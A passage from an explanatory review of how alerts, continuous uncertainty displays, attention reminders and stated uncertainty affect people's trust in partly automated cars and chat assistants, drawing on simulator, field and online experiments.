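This equals r only if successes and failures count equally, and Guo and Yang report that failures count more for most people. With their illustrative values, s = 20 and f = 50, trust would settle at 0.78 for a detector that is right 90% of the time and at 0.48 for one that is right 70% of the time. In this model, experience alone would leave most people trusting a detector too little.

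People also vary in how their trust changes. Guo and Yang distinguish "Bayesian decision makers", "oscillators" and "disbelievers" among the 39 people who had on-off alarms. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, likewise found three types among 130 people who used an imperfect threat detector. A false alarm rate that some users tolerate may therefore be too high for others.

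How far trust falls after an error also depends on the error's consequences. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people tried to recognise pictures with an aid that was sometimes wrong. Their trust fell further after a wrong recommendation if their final answer was also wrong. It also fell marginally further if they had chosen the right picture before seeing the recommendation. A false alarm about over-reliance is similar to this last case, because it questions a sound decision.

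### Whether false alarms always weaken the response

Some evidence outside the cockpit supports the cry-wolf effect. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* cites a fatal accident on an oil rig where the crew had switched off the general alarm so that false alarms would not wake people at night. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a controlled experiment in which people decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost. They were moderately less likely to follow a decision aid when it gave nine more false alarms, bringing the total to 38 of its 56 recommendations to salt.

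Other evidence suggests that the effect of false alarms depends on the circumstances. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note on public warnings, Mackie (2023) advises that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was false. This does not apply to repeated false alarms, although explanations can make people more willing to accept them. A trust alert could follow this advice by showing what triggered it, such as the user accepting five answers in a row without opening a source.

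Individual false alarms may also have little effect on trust. In *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019), trust fell within ten seconds of 25.2% of false alarms and rose after 18.5%. Some of those changes might have happened without an alarm, so the figures don't show how much the false alarms contributed.

A weaker response to alarms can be reasonable. In Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, an unnecessary repair carried the same penalty as a missed fault. Acting on every on-off alarm would have led to about 39 mistakes, and ignoring all of them to about 29, so the students who ignored many of them were responding sensibly. If users dismiss a trust alert because it is right only 7% of the time, making it louder or more insistent would leave them worse off unless the mistakes it prevents are serious enough to justify the interruptions.

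## Partly automated cars: uncertainty displays and attention reminders

Many new cars can keep their lane and hold a set distance from the car in front, but the driver must still watch the road and take over when the system reaches a limit. Drivers who rely on the system too much may pick up a phone, or may see a hazard and wrongly expect the car to brake for it. Researchers have used driving simulators to test continuous uncertainty displays as a remedy. Many cars on the road use event-triggered alerts called attention reminders, which appear when a driver seems to have stopped paying attention.

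### A heartbeat that speeds up in fog

In 2013, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues used seven bars in the instrument cluster to show drivers how uncertain a simulated car was. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues report in *Automation Transparency* that drivers with the bars could look away from the road for longer than drivers without them, but took over faster when they had to.

Kunze and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 34 people. For 20 minutes, a simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles an hour while the participants searched for targets on a tablet. Fog came and went at four levels of thickness. One group also saw an animated heartbeat, which rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog. At the end, in thick fog, the car asked everyone to take over, seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

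| | Takeover request only | Heartbeat and takeover request |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about surrounding traffic answered correctly | 49% | 68% |
| Time to first response | 2.36 s | 2.09 s |
| Shortest time to collision | 1.64 s | 2.77 s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |

All of these differences were significant except the one in time to first response. Drivers with the heartbeat display reacted about as quickly as the others but kept a larger safety margin and steered less sharply, probably because they already knew more about the traffic around them.

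Both groups received the takeover request, so the experiment compares an alert alone with an alert plus a display, a comparison Okamura and Yamada's drone experiments did not make. Adding the display was clearly better than the alert alone. However, the heartbeat screen also turned red for half a second whenever the rate rose, and this brief signal may account for part of the benefit.

During the drive, participants rated how much they trusted the car to drive safely, as a percentage. Only drivers with the heartbeat display lowered their ratings as the fog thickened, even though everyone could see the fog. The change was in the right direction, but Kunze and colleagues had no measure of the car's reliability at each level of fog to compare it with, and some drivers may have repeated what the display suggested. Their glances are stronger evidence. When thick fog arrived, drivers with the display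 shifted about 22% of their viewing time from the tablet to the road, while the other group's attention did not change significantly.

The display also had drawbacks. Drivers spent 12% of their time looking at it in the run-up to the takeover request. They solved fewer search puzzles than the other group even in clear air, reported more effort, and disliked having to keep checking for changes. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep up this effort over months of driving in a car that rarely fails. They suggest signals that people can notice without looking straight at them.

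The experiment tested only one failure, which happened when the displayed heart rate was at its maximum. A real car may also fail when its displayed uncertainty is low, and drivers who had learned to relax at a slow heartbeat might respond worse than drivers with no display.

In a follow-up study, *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) displayed uncertainty separately for different functions of the car. Less experienced drivers benefited most, and interviews suggested that the extra workload was a major obstacle to those benefits.

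A less demanding option is to show uncertainty only when it matters. Kunze and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a schematic face with an uncertain expression appeared in unclear situations, and drivers kept a longer time to collision. The face worked more like an alert triggered by the system's state than a continuous display.

### Seeing how close cruise control is to its limit

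Adaptive cruise control manages only a car's speed and its distance from the car in front. In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2006) tested a continuous display of the system's limits with 24 drivers in a simulator. The system could use only a third of the car's braking power, and in heavy traffic the car in front often braked too hard for the system to keep a safe distance.

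The display was a yellow shape that moved and changed size:

- It moved down as the car got closer, in seconds, to the one in front.
- It grew taller as the time to collision shortened.
- It grew wider as the difference in speed increased.
- It was a triangle when the gap was closing or steady, and a trapezoid when the car in front was pulling away.

Dashed lines marked the point where the system would run out of braking power. In rain, the shape faded as the sensors became less reliable, and it froze when the sensors stopped detecting the car ahead.

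In traffic, drivers without the display braked later as the failures became more severe, while those with it responded about equally quickly regardless of severity. Drivers without the display had five collisions and those with it had none (p = 0.025). Outside the failures, both groups used cruise control about two-thirds of the time, so the display did not simply make people wary of it. In rain, the display had no significant effect on how drivers responded to failures, but most drivers had already switched cruise control off, which left few failures to respond to.

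Seppelt and Lee also sorted drivers' takeovers into safe and unsafe types. Among the types typical of traffic, they counted 16 safe takeovers with the display and 6 without it. Takeovers of the safest type came with over nine seconds left before a possible collision. But they also counted 35 unsafe takeovers with the display and 31 without it, so the display seems to have added early takeovers without eliminating late ones.

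Some of the benefit may have depended little on trust in the automation. The display also helped people keep a steadier distance when they drove without cruise control, because it showed information about the car ahead that is hard to judge by eye. Drivers could use that information to brake sooner without changing their opinion of the system.

### Why a continuous signal can give more notice

A warning that sounds when cruise control reaches its limit gives no information about how close it was to that limit a moment earlier. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind a slower one and closing at 10 metres per second. If the car in front keeps its present speed, the braking needed to avoid a collision is

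closing speed² / (2 × distance) = 10² / (2 × 40) = 1.25 m/s².

The system in the experiment could brake at up to 0.28 g, or about 2.75 m/s², so this situation would use 45% of its capacity. If the car in front keeps braking, then a second later the gap is 28.5 metres and the closing speed is 13 metres per second. The braking needed is 2.96 m/s², just over the limit, and a collision is about 2.2 seconds away. A warning set to the limit would have sounded only just before this point, while a driver watching the display could have seen the shape growing towards the line for most of that second.

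The designer could set the warning to sound at 45% instead, but it would then go off during many ordinary slowdowns that the system can handle, with the usual effects of false alarms.

A display needs no threshold, and drivers can also learn from it. A driver who sees the shape come close to the line a dozen times without crossing it can learn which situations use up the system's braking power. A driver who only hears warnings learns about the system's limits when it reaches them, and may have a poor idea of which situations lead up to them.

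The main objection to a constant display is that it distracts people from driving. Supporters of a design approach called display-by-exception make this argument, and would show information only when the automation fails and needs immediate attention. Drivers in Kunze and colleagues' study spent 12% of their viewing time on the heartbeat, which suggests that the distraction is real.

The 2006 paper concludes that informing drivers "may be more effective than warning drivers", but it compared the display only with no display, not with warnings. *Keeping the driver in the loop* (Seppelt and Lee, 2019) later reported two experiments with 48 drivers. The first directly compared cruise control that gave discrete warnings with cruise control that continuously showed how close it was to its limits. Drivers with continuous feedback relied on the system more appropriately, more often responded to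 failures before they became urgent, and understood the system better.

The second experiment compared visual, auditory and combined displays, and the combined display did best. Sound may reduce the need to keep glancing at a screen, but Seppelt and Lee caution that continuous feedback works only if designers limit its demands on drivers' eyes and attention.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a continuous display can do better than alerts. But it does not isolate the effect of timing, because the display and the warnings carried different information. Warnings that also showed how much braking power remained might have performed closer to the display. The car's state triggered these warnings, so the result also does not show how a display would compare with alerts triggered by a driver's over-reliance.

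### How attention reminders escalate

Attention reminders have a user-state trigger. Some cars measure whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, and others use a camera to follow the eyes or head. If the driver does not respond to the first reminder, stronger ones follow. The Autopilot system in the 2020 Tesla Model 3 used four stages:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A small grey icon, a flashing blue light and a message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly |
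| 2 | The icon turns red, the light flashes faster and a short tone sounds |
| 3 | Two short tones sound |
| 4 | A large red icon and a continuous tone; the car slows down and Autopilot is unavailable for the rest of the drive |

The first stage is mild to avoid annoying or startling drivers. Sound comes next because a driver who is looking away may not see a message. The slowdown and lockout are for drivers who cannot respond or who choose to ignore the earlier stages.

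In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how 14 drivers who had never used partial automation responded to this sequence over a month. The researchers were from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each driver received a Model 3 fitted with cameras and about an hour and a half of training, and none was told to drive differently from usual.

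Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. They stopped 98% of the reminders at the first stage. Sixteen reminders escalated to a lockout, 12 of them with the same driver.

The sensor in the steering wheel detected turning force, so a hand merely resting on the wheel did not register. The driver already had at least one hand on the wheel in about half of the first-stage reminders with clear video, and in eight of the nine lockouts with usable video. The system therefore gave many false alarms about hands being off the wheel, although some of those drivers may still have been inattentive.

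The reminder also drew drivers' eyes from the road. In the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder, drivers looked at the road 77% of the time. This fell to 56% while the reminder was showing, because they looked at the central screen where the message appeared. The share rose to 74% afterwards.

### Learning to satisfy the monitor

Drivers' behaviour changed over the month:

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
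|---|---|---|
| Reminders that stopped at stage 1, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Driver had a hand on the wheel when the reminder began | 80% | 43% |

In the periods around first-stage reminders, the share of time that drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. The share spent looking away from both the road and the central screen rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on phones, food and other activities unrelated to driving. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. A designer who looked only at escalated reminders and lockouts would miss these changes and think the system was working.

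Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could do something else before the reminders became unpleasant. They disengaged more often but for shorter periods. This may be safer than long lapses, since crash risk generally rises the longer a driver looks away. But short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are worth little, as IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) points out.

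The system made this easy because drivers could stop a reminder without looking at the road. They usually nudged the wheel, sometimes with a knee, and in 14% of cases they turned a dial on the wheel. Just holding the wheel did not prevent reminders, so drivers may also have had less reason to keep their hands on it.

The reminders also became more accurate as the drivers became less careful. In the first week, most reminders interrupted drivers who already had a hand on the wheel, but by the fourth week most went to drivers who didn't. Because an alert's accuracy can improve when people drive less carefully, designers need to know how people are driving as well as how often the alerts are right.

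The study has no comparison group without reminders, so it can't show how attentive the drivers would otherwise have been. The drivers were also getting used to an unfamiliar car. The researchers examined behaviour only from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it, which is a poor guide to attention over a whole journey. IIHS calls escalating reminders "very effective" at changing behaviour, and the fall in lockouts is consistent with this, but most of those lockouts involved one driver.

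Studies of Volvo's Pilot Assist, which also steers and controls speed, found similar changes over time. According to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), after a month with the system, ten drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

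A later Volvo study, which IIHS summarises, followed 29 people for four weeks each. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Those who drove before Volvo updated the attention reminders became more distracted in the second half of the month. Those who drove after the update did not, but they were distracted more than 30% of the time from the beginning. The researchers had also started to recruit only people who drove a lot on highways, and they could not say whether the update caused the difference.

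### Tesla's recall

US regulators have also questioned whether Tesla monitors drivers well enough. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that made the warnings more prominent and could suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to respond.

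In April 2024, the agency closed its original investigation and opened another into whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars had still been involved in crashes. The cars that Mueller and colleagues studied used software from 2021 and 2022, before Autopilot used the cabin camera to monitor drivers. Their results therefore show the weaknesses of the earlier design, but not whether the update fixed them.

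Other carmakers have similar problems. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that many vehicles do not adequately check whether the driver is looking at the road or ready to take control, and that many lack reminders that are early and forceful enough.

Drivers would find it harder to get around an eye-tracking camera by nudging the wheel with a knee. But the camera would still measure behaviour, and a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. Mueller and colleagues suggest that reminders should start earlier and escalate faster for people who keep disengaging. In their data, three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to turn Autopilot back on during the same trip, which suggests that a lockout needs a clearer explanation.

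### Inattention without overtrust, and overtrust without inattention

Drivers may stop watching the road for reasons other than trusting the car too much. Mueller and colleagues mention phone habits and the need to stay alert when driving becomes monotonous. A reminder suits these drivers well if their beliefs about the car are already accurate.

Reminders are less able to help when drivers misunderstand what the automation can do. Seppelt and Lee cite a 1995 experiment in which drivers approached a queue of stopped vehicles and did not intervene because they believed that cruise control would handle it. A reminder to hold the wheel or look ahead would not have told them that the car was about to fail. A continuous display can show the system's limits, which those drivers needed to know.

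Trust and attention are connected. In Kunze and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the car more checked the road and instruments less often. Mueller and colleagues cite a survey in which drivers said that things they were not supposed to do at the wheel were safer with partial automation on. Attention reminders may interrupt these drivers many times without changing that belief. If nothing bad happens between reminders, the belief may even grow stronger.

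In its 2024 findings on Autopilot, the road safety agency identified both problems: a weak system for keeping drivers engaged and a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. More prominent reminders address the first problem directly, but they can close the gap only if drivers learn something about the car from them.

The field studies do not show whether that happens, because the researchers recorded hands, glances and activities but did not report how much drivers trusted the car. IIHS attributes the changes in the 2020 study to growing trust, but boredom or habit could produce the same behaviour. Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking drivers at the start and end of the month which situations the car could handle, then comparing their answers with its actual performance. This would also show whether drivers who have stopped triggering lockouts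 understand the car better or have only learned when to touch the wheel.

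## Chat assistants: disclaimers, warnings and stated uncertainty

A car's attention reminder deals with one risk, a driver who isn't ready to take over. Chat assistants answer questions on almost any subject, so a single reliability figure would mean little. They also often receive no information about whether a user checked an answer or whether it was right, which makes trust drift hard to detect.

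A designer can choose among three policies. A standing notice is a reminder, shown with every answer, that the assistant can make mistakes. A triggered warning appears only when a user seems too trusting. With selective uncertainty, the assistant mentions its doubts only when they should affect what the user does, for example by suggesting that someone check a drug dose before taking it. Researchers have mostly tested these policies separately, on different tasks, so any comparison between them is indirect.

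### Accepting an answer instead of admitting ignorance

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured how people respond to an assistant that is wrong but expresses no doubt. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. Some could also get advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong because online text rarely mentions such details.

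| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Didn't know: no AI | Didn't know: AI | Right: no AI | Right: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically, as AI advice does above many search results. In the others, people had to ask for it. Either way, people with access to AI were almost never willing to say that they didn't know. They also gave fewer right answers than people without it, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. In experiment 2, unpaid participants with AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without it.

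Payment helped a little. People gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for saying they didn't know, so answering was worthwhile only if they had at least an even chance of being right. In experiment 4, paid participants with AI were right 14% of the time and wrong about 79% of the time, so they lost about 6.5 cents a question, while those without AI lost less than a cent. Where people could choose whether to ask for advice, payment made them ask less often.

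Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who follow such poor advice can't be sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But participants had no way of knowing that the advice was poor. Someone whose usual assistant is right most of the time might reasonably expect it to know the colour of a uniform, and would need some sign that it was less reliable on this kind of question. The researchers also say that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces people's admissions of ignorance as much. Newer models often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly.

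### A notice with every answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a standing notice on 400 people. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong. Each person saw one of four versions:

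- the advice alone
- the advice followed by a notice that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem"
- the advice with red highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability
- advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

Bo and colleagues compared how often people followed right advice with how often they followed wrong advice. On the logic questions, only the notice significantly improved the ratio between the two. Highlighting and unstated answers made people more likely to reject wrong advice, but also seemed to make them more likely to reject right advice.

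This ratio can rise even if people get no better at judging advice. Suppose someone follows 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, a ratio of 1.33. If they become less willing to follow advice but no better at telling right from wrong (the same sensitivity, d′), they might follow 53% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, which raises the ratio to about 1.77. The result for the notice is stronger evidence of better judgment than a higher ratio alone, because over-reliance and under-reliance both fell.

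When people estimated the beans in jars, however, the notice made them move less towards the advice without making them better at choosing when to follow it. One likely reason is that people can reread a logic question to check an argument, but they can't count beans hidden behind other beans. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups on either task. Across all groups, advice raised accuracy on the logic questions from 36% to 46%. It would have reached 62% if people had followed the AI only when it was right and they were wrong.

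Participants typically finished in under ten minutes, so they had little time to get used to the notice. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a notice that never changes. They suggest showing it only when errors are especially likely, which would make it an event-triggered alert.

A single warning before the task can also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 198 people classified invented tissue samples with an AI that was always wrong about one type. Half of them first read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The warned group misclassified about 17% of the samples that the AI got wrong, compared with about 30% for the unwarned group. Both groups did about equally well on the remaining samples, so the warning doesn't seem to have caused under-reliance.

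Another of their experiments shows why accurate beliefs about a system may not be enough to prevent overreliance. People who had been told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its bad advice less often than people who had been told nothing. Yet those who had been told nothing later estimated its error rate most accurately, so their trust was well calibrated on average.

The tissue task was easy to do without help, and anyone who looked carefully could notice the AI's mistakes, so a reminder to look was useful. It would have helped less with the film questions, because the people answering them could not look at the film. In a further experiment on the tissue task, people with both AI and a warning still made more errors than people without AI.

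### Doubt in words and colours

An assistant can also express doubt about a particular answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". "I'm fairly sure it's" means much the same as "I'm pretty sure it's", but its rate was 68%. That difference may be due to chance, because every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. The gap between the doubtful and certain phrases is much too large to be due to chance.

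How an assistant words its uncertainty also matters. Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective, according to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026). Perhaps people are more likely to apply a doubt to the answer they are reading when the assistant states it as its own.

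Phrases such as "I'm not sure" can improve calibration only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones. If an assistant began every answer that way, the phrase would be a more strongly worded permanent disclaimer, and people would reject many correct answers.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested how finely an assistant should mark its uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, with answers from a language model that was right on four and wrong on four. Participants could search the web or follow links before answering. One group saw no uncertainty information, and each of the others saw it at a different level of detail:

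- **Whole answer:** a bar showed one percentage, which the model had estimated when asked.
- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram showed the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- **Words:** darker red marked words that the model had been less likely to choose.

The word scores are calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the fragments that make up each word. If a word consists of three fragments with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their geometric mean is about 0.71, so the display shows an uncertainty of 29%. This measures how predictable the wording was, not whether the claim is true. Uncertainty may be high in a correct sentence because two synonyms were about equally likely, or low in a false sentence because its wording was predictable.

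Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often. A percentage for the whole answer or for each step did not increase agreement, but it lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People who saw a percentage for each step also checked other sources less, and seem to have relied on the percentages instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

The marked words may have made the unmarked ones look safe, much as describing one weakness can reassure people about everything else. But the study can't isolate the effect of detail, because each level also used a different method of estimating uncertainty and a different visual design. Villavicencio and colleagues kept the answer text the same and checked for obvious conflicts between the displays. They did not select answers by how good the uncertainty estimates were, because they wanted to reflect how current methods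 perform.

### A chatbot that compares two trust scores

To warn only overly trusting users, a chatbot needs some estimate of their trust. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built one that combines people's choices with their own ratings. CRiDiT stands for "Computational Risk-Sensitive biDirectional Trust". It maintains two scores between 0 and 1 and calculates

gap = human trust − machine trustworthiness.

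The program classifies the user as over-trusting if the gap is above a threshold, and as under-trusting if it is below the negative of that threshold. The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring.

CRiDiT shows over-trusting users a warning that the system can make mistakes and that they should verify its output, while under-trusting users see a message that the system generally performs well and that they can rely on it. It may also instruct the language model to correct an error or explain its limits. Because both scores and the gap are also on the screen, CRiDiT combines a continuous display with event-triggered alerts.

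Fifteen people used the chatbot, five for each kind of task, and the program recorded 144 steps. A hidden researcher did the work that a finished system would have to automate. They inserted faults into some answers, chose the instructions to the language model, and labelled events as good or bad with a severity rating. The machine score depended on those labels.

The table follows a person without legal training through the main steps of a legal session.

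| Step | What happened | Human trust | Machine score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The session began | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
| 3 | The researcher inserted a fault | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 |
| 4 | The participant reported more trust | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 |
| 5 | The researcher inserted another fault | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 |
| 6 | The participant reacted to the faulty answer | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 |
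| 8 | The chatbot corrected an answer | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 |
| 9 | The participant noticed an inconsistency | 0.650 | 0.730 | −0.080 |
| 10 | The participant had seen an explanation | 0.737 | 0.730 | +0.007 |

At step 5, the gap was 0.876 − 0.492 = 0.384, more than six times the threshold. The machine score falls when the researcher labels a fault, before the participant sees the answer, but the trust score can change only after the participant has rated it. At the next step, the participant's trust dropped to 0.650, which suggests that they had noticed the problem. The alert condition was therefore met at step 5 because of a new fault in the system and a delay in measurement, not because the participant's trust was drifting.

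Such an alert could still be useful, because it might arrive just in time for a bad answer. It would then be a system-state alert, which the program could give without estimating anyone's trust. The program would still have to identify the answer as bad, which the hidden researcher could do but an ordinary chatbot often can't.

### Why every session began in under-trust

CRiDiT took its initial machine score of 0.925 from the language model's result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The program divides evidence about trustworthiness into supporting, opposing and undecided parts. The score is the supporting part plus half of the undecided part, so the initial score was 0.85 + 0.15 ÷ 2 = 0.925.

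The human trust score came from a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 7. The program converted each answer to (answer − 1) ÷ 6 and took the average. A person would have needed an average answer of about 6.2 to start within 0.06 of the machine score. The participants' starting scores ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, so the program classified all 15 as under-trusting before they had asked anything.

The two numbers were on the same scale but measured different things. An answer of 5 out of 7 expresses fairly positive feelings, not a belief that the system will be right 67% of the time. A test of general knowledge also doesn't establish how well a model can weigh evidence in an employment dispute. The questionnaire's scoring was also flawed, because it gave higher trust scores to people who were more worried about privacy or more averse to risk.

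This matters because the program responds to under-trust by encouraging reliance, so it could push cautious users to rely more on a chatbot that had not yet shown it could do their task. Ding and colleagues recommend starting from evidence about similar tasks, or leaving the user unclassified until there is enough evidence.

The thresholds did not work as intended either. Legal tasks had the lowest threshold because mistakes there would be most serious, but they met the alert condition least often, on 64% of steps, compared with 82% for financial tasks. Overall, the gap exceeded the threshold on 103 of the 144 steps, and a warning that appears this often is not very different from a standing notice. The gap would have exceeded even a threshold of 0.15 about half of the time.

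### What the warnings and corrections did

The warning on its own left the trust score unchanged on 21 of 26 over-trust steps. The score also stayed the same on 19 of the 29 steps where the person was classified as well calibrated and, under the program's rules, should have seen no warning. So there is no sign that the warning lowered trust.

The warning may still have made people more careful. The score depended mostly on whether they accepted an answer, with a weight of about 85%, and only slightly on their ratings. Someone who saw the warning, checked the answer, found it correct and accepted it would have looked the same as someone who ignored the warning. The score also responded slowly to real problems and did not change after 16 of 25 inserted faults.

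Corrections narrowed the gap on all six over-trust steps where the chatbot made one, so they seem much more effective. But this was partly built into the calculation, because the researcher recorded each correction as good evidence about the machine, which raised its score and reduced the gap. The corrections narrowed the gap by making the system more deserving of the trust it already had, not by making people more cautious. Human trust rose on three of the six steps.

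For the user, a corrected answer is usually better than a warning about a wrong one. Explanations that added information without correcting anything narrowed the gap on only one of four over-trust steps and raised human trust on three. CRiDiT's rules had prescribed explanations for over-trust and corrections for under-trust, but Ding and colleagues now recommend swapping them. The numbers are too small to be conclusive, and the researcher chose when to intervene, often after a person's trust had fallen.

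Comments from participants suggest another problem with reducing trust to one number. Participants tolerated incomplete answers to open-ended questions but not inaccurate answers to questions with a clear standard. One said that in professional work, "misuse of precise terms destroys trust". A single score can't show whether someone doubts the chatbot's legal vocabulary or its reasoning, so it gives little guidance on what to correct.

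### Learning from outcomes

*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) proposes a way to detect poor reliance without measuring trust. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that learns from the rewards of its past choices which option to choose in which circumstances. The paper's bandit takes as input the details of a case, the person's opinion, the AI's opinion and the decision the person is about to make. It estimates the best decision and marks each opinion as trustworthy if it matches that estimate. If the person is about to follow the AI and the AI's opinion doesn't match, the system could warn of over-reliance.

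Miscalibration can be measured as the difference between the best possible reward and the reward people earned. In one set of records, endoscopists made 8,619 diagnoses of lesions with AI advice, and each diagnosis scored one point if right and minus one if wrong. They scored 5,979 points in total, which is 2,640 short of perfect and means they were right about 85% of the time. The AI alone was right about 87% of the time, and the best bandit algorithm about 96%.

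Across three sets of past data, the best algorithm earned about 14% to 51% more than people had with AI advice. But a different algorithm did best on each set. The one that best predicted whether released defendants would break their conditions did worse at diagnosing lesions than endoscopists without AI. The lesion records come from only 504 videos, diagnosed an average of about 17 times each, so the algorithm may have partly learned to recognise cases whose answers it had already seen.

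No one used the indicator while making these decisions, so the results measure how well an algorithm could decide, not whether people would take its advice. The algorithm also needs prompt feedback on whether each decision was right. A chat assistant may get that feedback when a program it wrote fails to run, but it rarely gets feedback on whether someone acted on bad advice about a lease.

### Rules for when a model should express doubt

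Stating uncertainty only in some answers leaves more to the language model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline in an earlier version, with less authority than the rule against lying.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty and transparency as "being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". Another value, human agency, means helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves. Together, these values are a reason to tell people about doubts that affect their choices. A model could not decide from honesty alone which of its many small doubts to leave out.

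Anthropic, the maker of Claude, takes a similar approach. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the company intends Claude to have, and plays a large part in training. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz lists calibration among the constitution's standards of honesty and quotes its argument that people must be able to trust what AI systems tell them as those systems become more capable and influential. Calibration governs how strongly Claude should express a claim, but whether a doubt is worth raising also depends on what the user is going to do.

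That decision can be written as a simple rule. Suppose checking an answer would reveal any mistake, and the user won't check unless the assistant suggests it. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the assistant should express doubt when

(1 − p) × cost of a mistake > cost of checking.

Suppose an answer takes two minutes to check. If a wrong bus time would delay the user by ten minutes, the assistant should mention its doubt only when it is less than 80% sure. If a mistake on a tax form would take ten hours to fix, it should mention its doubt whenever it is less than about 99.7% sure. An assistant that is 95% sure of both answers should therefore give the bus time plainly but suggest checking the tax answer.

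To follow the rule, a model has to estimate its own accuracy, the user's stakes and how easily the user can check the answer. The last two are often missing from the question. Someone who asks how long cooked rice keeps may just be curious or may be about to serve it to guests. Under OpenAI's new guidance, models should use the conversation, memories and other context to understand what people intend, which could help. If the stakes remain unclear, the assistant can ask about them or say which uses of the answer would require checking it first.

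The model's wording must then lead the user to the right action. Someone who reads "I'm not sure" might abandon an answer that is probably right, whereas someone who reads "check the label for the maximum dose" knows exactly what to verify. The advice should also be something the user can do, since a vague warning is of little use to someone who can't judge the answer.

Written rules don't guarantee any of this. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* emphasises good judgment in situations that instructions don't cover. But Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. OpenAI has also said that its models do not yet fully follow the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report.

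### When the model is confidently wrong

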